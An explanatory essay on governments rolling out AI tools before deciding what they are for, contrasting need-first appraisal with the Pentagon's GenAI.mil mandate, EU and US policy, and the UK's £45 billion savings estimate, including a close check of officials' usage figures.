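# Adopting AI across government before deciding what it is for

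## What it means to adopt AI before deciding what it is for

In the 2020s many governments began giving their staff AI tools, or requiring staff to use them, before anyone had identified the problem the tools should solve. Most of these tools are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that can draft a letter, summarise a report or write computer code in response to a written request. The Pentagon offers several to its roughly three million people through a platform named GenAI.mil, and the United Kingdom is promoting the use of AI across its civil service.

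*Adoption-first* means supplying or requiring AI tools and leaving staff or departments to find uses for them. *Need-first* means starting from a problem, comparing ways to solve it, and choosing AI only if it does best. Adoption-first starts without a *use case*, which is a stated task, done for stated people, in which an AI tool should produce a stated result. "Answer claimants' letters within ten working days, with no more errors than now" describes a use case, but "Improve productivity with AI" is too vague for anyone to tell afterwards whether it failed.

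Whether a government decides what an AI tool is for before or after adopting it mainly affects whether the government can tell if the tool has worked. A tool may turn out to be very useful even if it was adopted without a purpose, or fail despite a careful business case.

### The usual order of a public investment

Governments have long had rules about this sequence. The UK government's are in its *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. It sets out six stages: rationale, objectives, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation and feedback. Officials first explain why the government needs to act and what would happen if it did not. They then set objectives, which must be specific, measurable and time-limited. They draw up options only after that, and should consider a wide range to reduce the risk of overlooking a better one.

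An option that does not meet the objectives cannot go on the shortlist. The exception is "business as usual", the outcome if current arrangements continue, which always stays on as the benchmark. Officials estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each option over its whole life. Because appraisals tend to be too optimistic, they raise the cost estimates and lower the benefit estimates. They also work out how far a key assumption would have to change before an option stopped being value for money.

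The evidence for all this may come from earlier studies or from new research, such as a *pilot*, a limited trial meant to inform a decision on whether to extend, change or stop a tool. A pilot is most useful when it has a *comparison group* of similar people or cases without the tool, which allows an estimate of what would have happened anyway. This group provides a baseline for the trial, as "business as usual" does for an analysis on paper.

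Departments therefore define the problem, list the options, run a trial, decide and then review. Because they list options after setting the objective, they also consider ones without AI, such as more staff, a simpler rule or older software, which may all meet it. The rejected options stay on the record, since a published case contains the objectives, the complete shortlist, the reasons for the choice and the plans for evaluation, according to the UK government's *Publishing business cases guidance for departments*.

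Adopting AI before deciding what it is for means choosing the tool first, rolling it out, and then looking for problems it could solve. Objectives are set last, if at all, and usually nobody has measured how things stood beforehand. *The pressure to use AI for everything, everywhere, all at once* (Gindraux, 2025), a service designer's critique of the trend, sums up the instruction as "find a reason to use AI and then go pilot." Such a pilot tests whether any work can be found for the tool, instead of whether the work needed the tool. Gindraux does allow that starting from a solution sometimes works.

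### A backlog of letters, handled both ways

Imagine a benefits office that receives 5,000 letters a week and answers 4,600. The pile stands at 22,000 and grows by 400 a week.

A need-first manager reads a sample of the letters before buying anything. Suppose the sample suggests that 2,000 of each week's letters come from people who only want to know whether their claim has arrived, because the office never acknowledges receipt. Another 1,250 come from people who misread one question on the form, and the remaining 1,750 need a caseworker's judgement. The manager sets an objective of answering every letter within ten working days by the end of the year, with no rise in errors. The manager then lists the options: carry on as now, hire more people, send an automatic text message when a claim arrives, rewrite the form, or buy an AI tool that drafts replies.

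If the text message stopped three quarters of the "has it arrived?" letters, 3,500 letters would come in each week, staff would answer 4,600, and the pile would be gone in 20 weeks. If the drafting tool cut the time for a reply from 15 minutes to 12, the same staff could answer 5,750 letters a week, and the pile would be gone in about 29 weeks. The office might well do both. These figures are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If most letters needed an individual answer, the text message would achieve little and the drafting tool would clear the pile faster. The office cannot know which option is faster until somebody reads the letters.

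The manager then runs a two-month trial, giving the drafting tool to half the teams and comparing how many days each half takes to give a correct reply. Before the trial starts, the manager decides what result would end it, which takes some nerve. Gindraux quotes Mickin Sahni, who leads an AI lab at the company Ad Hoc, on the need to accept that AI may not have solved the problem.

An adoption-first manager gives everyone in the office a chatbot and an email encouraging them to use it. Some caseworkers draft replies with it, while others tidy their emails or summarise meetings. After three months, a survey finds that most staff use the tool and believe it saves them 20 minutes a day. This is a *time saving*, a reported or measured reduction in the time a task takes. A *realised benefit* is a saving or improvement that reaches the budget, the service or the public, and the survey contains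 no evidence of one. At 15 minutes a letter, the office's letter-writing amounts to the work of about 33 caseworkers. If each of them saved 20 minutes a day and spent it all on letters, the office would answer 220 more a week, but the pile of unanswered letters would still grow.

Adopting AI before deciding what it is for may still do some good. A caseworker might discover that the chatbot can translate letters in languages nobody in the office reads, a use that no list of options would have included. Defenders of adopting first value such discoveries highly because they think people find uses for a tool by using it.

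Meanwhile, the forms stay the same. Gindraux argues that AI could help people fill in a long form, but that shortening the form may be better. Shortening it requires policy changes, agreement among several teams and careful rewriting. Buying a chatbot licence requires none of these, which partly explains why it tends to come first.

### Why general-purpose AI invites the reversal

Older government software was made for a specific task, such as payroll, so a department knew what the software was for when it bought it. The same is true of much of the AI already in government. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined 200 examples for *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* and found that they often used fixed rules or established machine learning, and less often generative AI.

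*General-purpose AI* is a model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that can attempt many tasks. Developers also train or adapt smaller models for one field, such as medical diagnosis or legal research. A buyer can get a general-purpose model before choosing a task for it, without writing the specification in which buyers of older software had to say what the software was for.

AI also costs little to switch on. In September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, announced a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Agencies get half off the usage price, and GSA stresses that there is no access fee, no minimum order and no commitment to spend. British-style appraisal rules apply to significant spending and require effort in proportion to cost and risk, so a free or nearly free chatbot can avoid appraisal without anyone breaking a rule.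 That is sensible for a single licence, but across a whole government, the staff time spent learning the tool and checking its output is a large expense that doesn't appear on any invoice.

AI tools can attempt almost anything, so any manager can picture some use for them and few have grounds to refuse them. Any gains there are will be spread over hundreds of small tasks, each too slight to measure, and it is much easier to count users. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, already use large language models. The agency also processes federal pensions, and the number of users doesn't show whether retired officials get their money any sooner.

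Managers who would rather wait must also consider that staff can use chatbots on their own phones. *Unsanctioned use*, or "shadow AI", is staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved or does not know about. It gives managers a defensible reason to provide an official tool before they have a task for it.

### Three situations that look alike

Complaints about purposeless AI tend to run together three situations that call for different remedies.

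An agency can give everyone an AI tool without saying what problem it should solve. GSA's plan for its own use of AI comes close to this in its first tier, "enterprise access and cultural adoption", which gives every employee a general chatbot. The plan gives examples of use, such as drafting documents and summarising meeting notes, but its stated aims for the tier are broad adoption, productivity gains and knowledge management, none of which identifies a service that should get better. The remedy is to go back and find a problem, or else to treat the tool as office equipment and justify it by its price.

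**A problem, but no measure of success.** The benefits office knows that its letters are the problem and buys a tool to draft them, but nobody records waiting times beforehand. This seems to be very common. The OECD found that most governments lack processes for measuring spending efficiency, service quality and potential harms together. Without them, a government cannot identify the uses with high benefit and low risk, which is where the OECD wants it to start. A baseline is easy to record before launch but difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

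**A tool can spread to new uses.** The first use had a purpose and perhaps good evidence behind it. Suppose an office buys software to sort letters by topic, and a year later someone uses it to pick out claimants for fraud checks. Evidence that the software sorts letters well doesn't show that it can identify fraud. An *impact assessment*, a written examination of a system's purpose, expected benefit and risks before deployment, covers only the use its writers had in mind. An *AI register* or *inventory*, an official list of the AI systems that public bodies use, may still show only the original use. Each added use also deepens *lock-in*, a dependence on one supplier that makes it hard to leave, however good or bad the tool is. The remedy is to decide separately on each new use.

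A clear purpose does not guarantee good conduct. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a definite aim, to recover overpaid benefits, but its method was faulty, and in the late 2010s it issued unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people.

### Adoption as stated policy

Adoption-first is sometimes a habit that nobody chose. Some governments have also written something close to it into policy.

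The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, is a plan for spreading AI through industry and government. The Commission wants companies and public bodies to change how they approach problem-solving by adopting an "AI first policy", but it describes that policy in two ways. In the strategy, it encourages organisations to integrate AI, building on European products, while they evaluate its benefits and risks. On its *Apply AI Strategy* web page, it says "AI first" means that organisations consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. A department could follow the web page and remain need-first, since AI would be one option among others. Encouraging integration goes further and leans towards adopting AI before the department has decided what it needs.

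The Commission also argues that public administrations can help European AI startups grow by buying from them. This objective makes sense, but it is industrial policy, and a purchase could fully meet it even if the benefits office's backlog of letters kept growing.

The strategy binds no public body. For the public sector, the Commission promised a shared toolbox, money for up to four generative AI pilot projects, and a revision of its guidance on connecting public digital services to support "AI first" policies. In May 2026 its web page still gave the milder definition. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, has since backed the strategy. According to Digital Watch's *EU urged to accelerate AI deployment under new Apply AI strategy*, the committee complained of slow implementation and fragmented national approaches,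 and wanted strong safeguards for rights alongside the push for AI.

The Trump administration took a blunter approach in July 2025, when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended a mandate for all federal agencies to ensure, as far as practicable, that every employee whose work "could benefit" from frontier language models, the most capable ones available, has access to them and training in their use. Almost any desk job meets that test, because the models are general-purpose tools. Other parts of the plan come closer to starting from need. For instance, it calls for the Defense Department to evaluate its main workflows and list its priorities for automation. Both parties have shown enthusiasm for adopting AI, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) traces through three consecutive administrations.

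The aim of expanding access has largely been met. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* lists USAi, a platform GSA opened in August 2025 that lets agencies test chatbots and coding tools for free. By September 2026, GSA was reporting that its agreements with AI companies had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The official reason for these deals is that agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. Trying before buying is sensible, but it is a pilot only if someone has decided what question it should answer and what result would mean the answer is no. USAi includes dashboards, which GSA describes as a way to track performance, measure "maturity" and guide adoption.

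Specific uses are further behind. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the entries in the 2025 federal inventories that give a stage of deployment were still in a pilot or earlier. The inventories are self-reported and uneven, so the figure is rough. GovCIO Media's review of the plan's first year suggested that attention might now shift from launching initiatives to measuring outcomes.

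## GenAI.mil: the Pentagon tells three million people to use AI

The Pentagon was more cautious at first. In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the Deputy Secretary of Defense set up Task Force Lima within the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to find out where large language models could help the department. Its staff looked at possible uses, such as summarising an officer's email, and according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024), they gave equal attention to the weaknesses that could undermine each one.

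Over twelve months, Task Force Lima reviewed hundreds of workflows and sorted the promising uses into 15 areas, from battlefield decision support to health records, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*. The task force started with a technology and looked for tasks that suited it, so its approach was not strictly need-first, but it did want evidence before expansion. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) told leaders to deploy generative AI only where it was well suited, and to run pilots that would reveal its limits "before enterprise-wide deployment".

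When the task force closed in December 2024, a new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over, with $35 million for four pilots in 90-day stages. Radha Plumb, who then led the CDAO, said the department would scale up a tool "if warranted". She would not give a date for deployment, because that depended on how the tools performed in testing.

The armed services were also handing out their own chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, for unclassified work, in June 2024. The Army built CamoGPT, and some units used a third tool, AskSage. These were small cases of adopting AI before deciding what it was for. The Air Force Research Laboratory offered NIPRGPT so that personnel could build skills with it. Task Force Lima wanted the department to expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT so that staff would stop typing sensitive material into public chatbots, and its mission commander thought that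 using the technology was the only way to learn its limits. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over security and data concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

### The order of 9 December 2025

On 9 December 2025 the department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil. The platform gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and said AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day".

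Hegseth did name some activities. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) lists writing documents and conducting research, and notes that the platform could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The only result Hegseth promised was that "we will outpace our adversaries", which no unit could check. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, expected staff to find uses for it themselves. In DefenseScoop's launch-day report (2025), he looked forward to three million people "asking more about what they can use".

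The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January states GenAI.mil's official purpose as "democratizing AI experimentation and transformation" by giving all personnel access to leading models. GenAI.mil is one of the strategy's several "pace-setting projects," whose leaders must show progress to the Deputy Secretary every month.

Michael described the thinking behind those projects at a Hudson Institute event in June, according to the transcript of *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). When his office wants a way to shoot down drones, it sends companies a two-page description of the problem and asks for solutions. The warfighting AI projects also start from a need, such as cutting the time it takes to write orders in a conflict from weeks to an hour. But for GenAI.mil, he said, "we just put it in front of them", and case studies of what people were doing with it came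 afterwards.

### What staff made of it

A little over a week after the launch, DefenseScoop spoke to current and former personnel, from junior soldiers to senior officials, for *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Most spoke anonymously, and they were not chosen as a representative sample, so their accounts show what kinds of trouble arose but not how common each kind was.

A pop-up message reading "I want YOU to use AI" announced the platform. In one Army office, people wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Several interviewees complained that they had received no formal training and little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. The official launch coverage, republished by Joint Base San Antonio, pointed beginners to online training and mentioned that the tool reminds users to double-check its output, but evidently this information did not reach everyone or did not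 answer their questions.

One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the platform until somebody told him how, and "in what specific workflows". Others wanted to know who could see their questions, or how far to trust an AI-drafted risk assessment for a rifle range and who would be responsible if a mistake hurt someone.

A more technical complaint was about sources. Staff using the earlier military chatbots could build their own collections of documents for the model to search before it answered. A defence official said that GenAI.mil drew on stored web content by default, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn the setting off, but newcomers would not know to look for it. The Department of War's launch announcement presents the same feature as a safeguard, on the grounds that checking answers against the web reduces invented ones. Both could be true,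 because web search may well improve an answer about a public event and spoil one about a unit's own procedures. Whether the default was sensible therefore depends on the task, which the department had not specified.

Staff also lost tools they already had. The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT during 2026 but closed it on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. More than 700,000 people had used it. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, the Air Force gave them no tool to export their files and chats, and conceded in a memo that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need". One official said people were furious at getting less capability than before.

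Many people liked it, though. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the department had supplied, if not the best. Staff were using it for emails, memos, award nominations, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal wrote standard operating procedures for his company by giving the chatbot an outline and exact instructions. Its output included points he had not considered, and his superiors praised the result, but he warned that everything it produced needed proofreading. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got acceptable drafts that lacked military terminology and contained some "AI slop".

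The corporal's experience is good evidence for adopting AI before deciding what it is for. Nobody in Washington would have listed his company's procedures as a priority, and he had used only commercial chatbots before. His success also came from knowing what he wanted before he typed anything.

### From option to default

By early February 2026, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their standard AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy designated it the "mandated platform" for all its users. DefenseScoop also reported that the Pentagon had not been forthcoming about real-world uses.

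In April Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, announced that staff had built 100,000 agents (versions of a model set up to carry out a particular task) in two weeks. He said staff were innovating on their own, but also that "they're pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the platform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. In June the Department of War moved GAMECHANGER, an existing in-house tool, onto GenAI.mil. On 31 August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as announced in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By then Anthropic's Claude, which had been promised on the menu at launch, was caught up in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

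The Pentagon looked for ways to use GenAI.mil after launching it. By July, a GenAI.mil Task Force was sending experts to units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to fit AI into their work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Task Force Lima had done much the same job of matching tools to workflows, but before anyone decided on a rollout.

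The Pentagon also has to pay for the computing. In September Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said it scared him that AI was going into everything, because there was not enough capacity. He wanted models "fit for purpose", sized for each job (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That is hard to arrange on a platform meant for experimentation. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 to expand its computing, and Michael argued that it needs more capacity to expand its use cases (DefenseScoop, 2026, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*).

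### Counting the users

Officials have mostly reported the platform's progress as a number of users. Michael gave a user count in his opening statement to senators in May (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Others appeared in headlines, including Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) and Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

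| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | Everyone who had used it so far | DefenseScoop |
| April | 1.2 million | "Discrete users", apparently everyone so far | DefenseScoop |
| 19 May | 1.4 million | People who "have used" the tools | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day", in Michael's words | Hudson Institute |
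| Late June | 1.6 million | People who "have used" it | Department of War |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, period not stated | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People using it "pretty much every day" | Harper |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Most of these are running totals, which can only rise, and a sergeant who tried the chatbot once in December counts the same as one who uses it hourly.

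Michael's figure of 1.5 million daily users cannot be right, and he was almost certainly quoting the running total of people who had ever used GenAI.mil. Two weeks later the department put that total at 1.6 million, so almost everyone who had tried it would have had to be using it every day. The number of prompts is also too low. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported official figures of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts since launch, about 44 prompts per user. If 1.5 million people sent one prompt a day, they would reach 57 million in 38 days. The press repeated the claim, for example in The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

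The September figures conflict, because 2 million people cannot have used the platform in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it. The lower figure may have been out of date, since the total was already almost 1.7 million in early July and the platform added two popular chatbots at the end of August. The officials may instead have been counting different things.

The starting figure is even less reliable. Michael said that 80,000 people in the department were using AI in December 2025, and *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the growth rate calculated from that figure. But James Mazol, Michael's deputy, dated the 80,000 to the start of the second Trump term, in January 2025. NIPRGPT alone had passed 80,000 users within three months of its release in 2024, and it reached 700,000 before it closed. By June, GenAI.mil had a little more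 than twice NIPRGPT's total, which also counts everyone who ever tried it. That is still a quick rollout, but the increase is much smaller than one measured from 80,000.

The figure of half a million regular users is by far the most informative, although Mazol gave it as an estimate. People who use a tool almost daily, nine months on, probably get something from it. Such revealed preference is normally good evidence that a tool is useful, because people are free to choose another. Here the Secretary had ordered everyone to use the platform, the Navy had mandated it and the Air Force had shut down the alternative. Some of the use must therefore be obedience, but nobody can say how much.

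Usage counts do show that the system works at scale and that staff can reach it. They could also help show whether it meets the one clear need Task Force Lima identified, keeping sensitive material out of public chatbots. For that, the department would have to compare traffic to unapproved AI sites before and after the launch, and the table has no such comparison. The count of 100,000 agents is even less informative, since building an agent takes little effort and the total includes any that their makers never opened again.

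### The 200-hour report

The most quoted benefit of GenAI.mil is faster drafting of reports to Congress. At the Hudson Institute event, Michael said that staff could load their papers into the tool and have it draft a report in five hours "that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". In the transcript, he was speaking as an imagined employee discovering what the tool could do, and he named no report and mentioned no timing study. Journalists have treated the example as an actual result.

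Glassman's story is more concrete. A team left short-staffed by a federal resignation scheme owed Congress a report, and he told its members to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He did not identify the report, and the praise came from the people who wrote it, whose boss had told them which tool to use. Given the staff shortage, the report might otherwise have been late or poor. In that case the tool did help, but nobody knows by how much.

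If the 200-hour figure is accurate, there could still be a large saving after careful checking. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to trace each of a report's 300 factual statements to its source, checking would add 50 hours, bringing the total to 55, still far below 200. But if the 200 hours went mostly to getting data and agreement from other offices, a faster first draft would save little. Only a record of how staff spent their time before the change could show which was the case.

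Michael said little about accuracy. When the interviewer asked about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, he said there were risks in everything and compared the platform to a web browser, which also comes with rules about what staff may do. Such rules cover what people type and don't help with a wrong number in the output. He also mentioned an hour-long training session with Google, for which 50,000 people had signed up, about 3 percent of the users he claimed. The department expects individual users to check the output. The Next Web pointed out in June that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or other assessment of quality.

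The reports themselves may not be worth writing. Rogelberg cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, showing that the number Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. According to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*, Michael thinks these reports are repetitive and that only a handful of people read them. If he is right, the need-first answer is to ask Congress to drop some of them, much as the benefits office might rewrite its form. That would take negotiation with the committees that asked for them, whereas staff already have the chatbot. Easier drafting could also remove the department's reason to complain, so that Congress gets more pages without reading more of them.

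The savings are also small for an organisation of this size. Even if all 1,400 reports used to take 200 hours each and now take five, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 150 full-time staff out of three million. If GenAI.mil is worth its cost, most of its value must come from hundreds of smaller tasks like the corporal's.

### What an evaluation would need

Glassman doubts that anyone will measure all of this with "cold, hard metrics". He compares it to working out how much efficiency the department gained when PCs and Microsoft Word replaced typewriters. He says the share of staff using GenAI.mil does not much concern him and that he is waiting to see the efficiencies. The typewriter comparison is partly fair, because nobody can add up the time saved on millions of slightly quicker emails. But an evaluator could still time a sample of award nominations without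 valuing the whole platform.

Because everyone has an account, the department can no longer make the simplest comparison, between people with and without access, but it could still compare people with and without help from the GenAI.mil Task Force. The task force cannot visit every unit at once, so it could visit them in random order and use the units still waiting as the comparison group. Before the first visit, each unit would record how long a few common tasks take, from start to final signature, and how many come back for correction. Repeating these measurements six months later would show whether the visited units had improved more than the others. The task times would have to include time spent checking, and the department would have to weigh the cost of computing against any gains.

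Reports to Congress need a different test, because quality matters more than speed. Reviewers could check a sample of reports, some drafted with AI and some without, against the source documents, without knowing which were which. Committee staff could say whether each report contained the information they had asked for. Someone would also have to decide beforehand what error rate would be high enough to stop using AI for these reports.

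The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) found that the CDAO was overdue in producing its AI adoption plan and policy. On 29 June 2026, the Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, issued a memo, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), opening a review of whether officials have acted on that report and four others. Those four cover language technology in the intelligence agencies, an AI system called Maven and, in two cases, quantum technology. GenAI.mil is not among the subjects, and the review covers only the status of old recommendations, not whether a newer tool works. The office may revise the objective, however, and has invited managers to suggest additions.

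## The United Kingdom's drive to put AI across the civil service

Unlike the Pentagon, which started with an order to log in, the British government started with a plan. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 proposals for using AI to raise economic growth and make the state more efficient. Ministers promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) contrasts that phrase with a much patchier picture inside departments. For public services the plan set out three steps, "scan, pilot, scale": watch for promising tools, try them out, and extend the ones that work. About a week later the government followed the plan with a figure of £45 billion a year.

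### From action plan to taskforce

Ministers argued that the state was expensive and its services were getting worse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) reported that satisfaction with public services had fallen from 79 to 68 percent in a decade and that 47 percent of central government services still had no digital route. Starmer wrote that record taxes and spending had not improved front-line services and promised to fight an "overcautious and flabby" state, according to The Independent's *Starmer vows to fight ‘flabby state’ with root and branch reform*.

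He also said that nobody should spend time on a task that AI or other digital technology could do better and quicker, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. This rule compares people with machines only on tasks that already exist, so it is less need-first than it sounds. In the benefits office imagined earlier, a machine might well answer the "has my claim arrived?" letters faster than a caseworker, but the office would do better to confirm each claim by text message so that people had no need to write.

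The *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers conference* gave another reason, that AI already works in some places. Its examples included AI Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations, and DERM, which helps hospitals triage patients with suspected skin cancer. The Deputy Prime Minister concluded that AI should become established throughout the state. Each tool does a single task, so the examples are good evidence for building more such tools but weak evidence for spreading AI everywhere.

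Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer, moved the work to the centre of government in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), his AI Taskforce sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet and leads on AI adoption across the public sector. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. Burnham's reasons were mostly economic. He wants AI to power "a new industrial revolution" with growth in every postcode.

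The Cabinet Office cites the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce as a model for the AI Taskforce because it was an empowered unit that answered to the Prime Minister. But the Vaccines Taskforce had one result to deliver, doses of a vaccine that worked, and clinical trials could show whether it had succeeded. The Cabinet Office says the AI Taskforce's "fundamental purpose" is to direct and implement the government's AI strategy, and no comparable test could show whether it had done so.

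In November the Cabinet Secretary, Dame Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, updated her published objectives to include leading the adoption of AI (Hill, 2026, *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall*). She opened her annual lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November with a story about her second day in the job, in 2000 (Romeo, 2026, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*). Facilities staff took away her six chairs with arms and brought four without, because she was one grade lower than they had thought. She said that probably nobody had intended to spend public money rearranging furniture, but the rules had produced that result. An objective to lead AI adoption carries a similar risk, since a department can meet it without improving any service.

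Think tanks broadly agreed with Romeo's diagnosis but thought her remedies fell short. In Demos' *Cabinet Secretary’s lecture on the future civil service* (2026), its policy director, Jess Sargeant, said Romeo had identified the right issues, including using AI to make public services more human, but wanted a clearer answer to what the future civil service is for. The Institute for Government's *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* called for urgent reform to follow her warning of a "burning platform".

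### Where the £45 billion comes from

In its January 2025 review, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that full digitisation of public services could yield over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4 to 7 percent of public spending. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it a "jackpot". The headline on the government's press release, *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, left out the productivity benefits, although much of the £45 billion is working time and not money that ministers could spend on something else.

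A minister gave the House of Lords the breakdown in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), a copy of the official record. Automating routine tasks accounts for £36 billion, reducing fraud through digital checks for £6 billion, and moving services online for £4 billion. These figures add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, told MPs in a note that a central digital unit had reached this total by analysing central government, the NHS and the police and scaling up the results to the whole public sector. The Lords answer describes a narrower starting point, an analysis of the civil service with case studies added. If that version is right, officials applied findings about the civil service, which has roughly 520,000 people according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall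 Monitor 2026* (2026), to some six million public sector workers, including nurses, teachers and council staff.

Clark's note gave £36 billion as the cautious end of a range that ran up to £72 billion. The higher figure would raise the total to about £82 billion, which is probably where "4 to 7 percent" comes from, since public spending is around £1.2 trillion. The note gave no date for achieving any of it.

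In April the government told Parliament that it expected a "sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable, meaning that they could reduce budgets, but it gave no figure and did not yet know how much investment the savings would need. In a May answer, it declined to break the total down by department and said the estimate served to highlight "the value at stake", according to a copy on Parallel Parliament. Any project would still need its own appraisal under the Green Book.

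That defence is reasonable up to a point, because a rough total can show that a subject deserves attention, provided that each project is then justified separately. The Treasury seems to have treated the total in this way. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records that when a member asked why the £45 billion was missing from the June 2025 Spending Review, the minister replied that it was a long-term estimate of potential. The Treasury instead required every department to make savings and efficiencies of at least 5 percent by 2028-29.

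Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" and also "a guess". She expected some quick gains from automating large tasks that do not depend on old computer systems. She expected many more projects to follow, each needing perhaps a year and a half of investment to save 1 percent and occupying people who could have been doing something else. She did not think anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had arrived.

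### How much of it is AI

The government has never published how much of the £45 billion estimate depends on AI. The estimate also covers simpler processes, online forms and fraud checks, many of which need no AI. According to Clark's note, using AI to streamline services could cut baseline spending by 31 percent. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, told MPs that AI had become synonymous with savings, although better design and ordinary digital services save money too.

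The closest thing to an answer came in April 2026, in the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), official guidance for people who write business cases. In it, the Government Digital Service (GDS) estimates that AI could be worth £6.3 billion a year in the civil service, and "AI and automation" £23.7 billion in health, education and the police. These total £30 billion, about two thirds of the £45 billion, but that is only a rough guide to the AI share because GDS produced the two estimates separately and the larger one includes other kinds of automation.

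GDS used a language model to produce the civil service figure. The model split 200,000 job descriptions into more than 1.5 million tasks and scored how far current AI tools could assist with or automate each one. In the version GDS offers to departments, the scores run from 0 to 1, and an analyst can then estimate the hours staff spend on the exposed tasks and multiply them by hourly pay. For example, if a caseworker paid £24 an hour spends three hours a day drafting letters and AI could save half that time, the estimated benefit is £36 a day. An analyst can produce this estimate without timing the caseworker, testing a tool or checking whether the letters are needed.

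Only £1.1 billion of the £6.3 billion is a reduction in costs, which GDS puts at 5.3 percent of the pay bill. The other £5.2 billion is productivity, meaning time that staff could spend on something else. The civil service is the only part of the public sector for which the government has published this split, and about a sixth of the benefit there could be cut from budgets. That is hard to reconcile with the "sizable proportion" that ministers had promised across the public sector.

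The framework also appears to make a mistake in equating the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value each hour at £1,000. The 5.3 percent figure implies a pay bill of about £21 billion, or roughly £40,000 a year for each civil servant, which is about £24 an hour. At that rate, £5.2 billion would pay for more than 200 million hours, or about 400 a year for each person. Either the hours or the money is wrong by a factor of about 40, and a department that used the figure in a business case would repeat the error.

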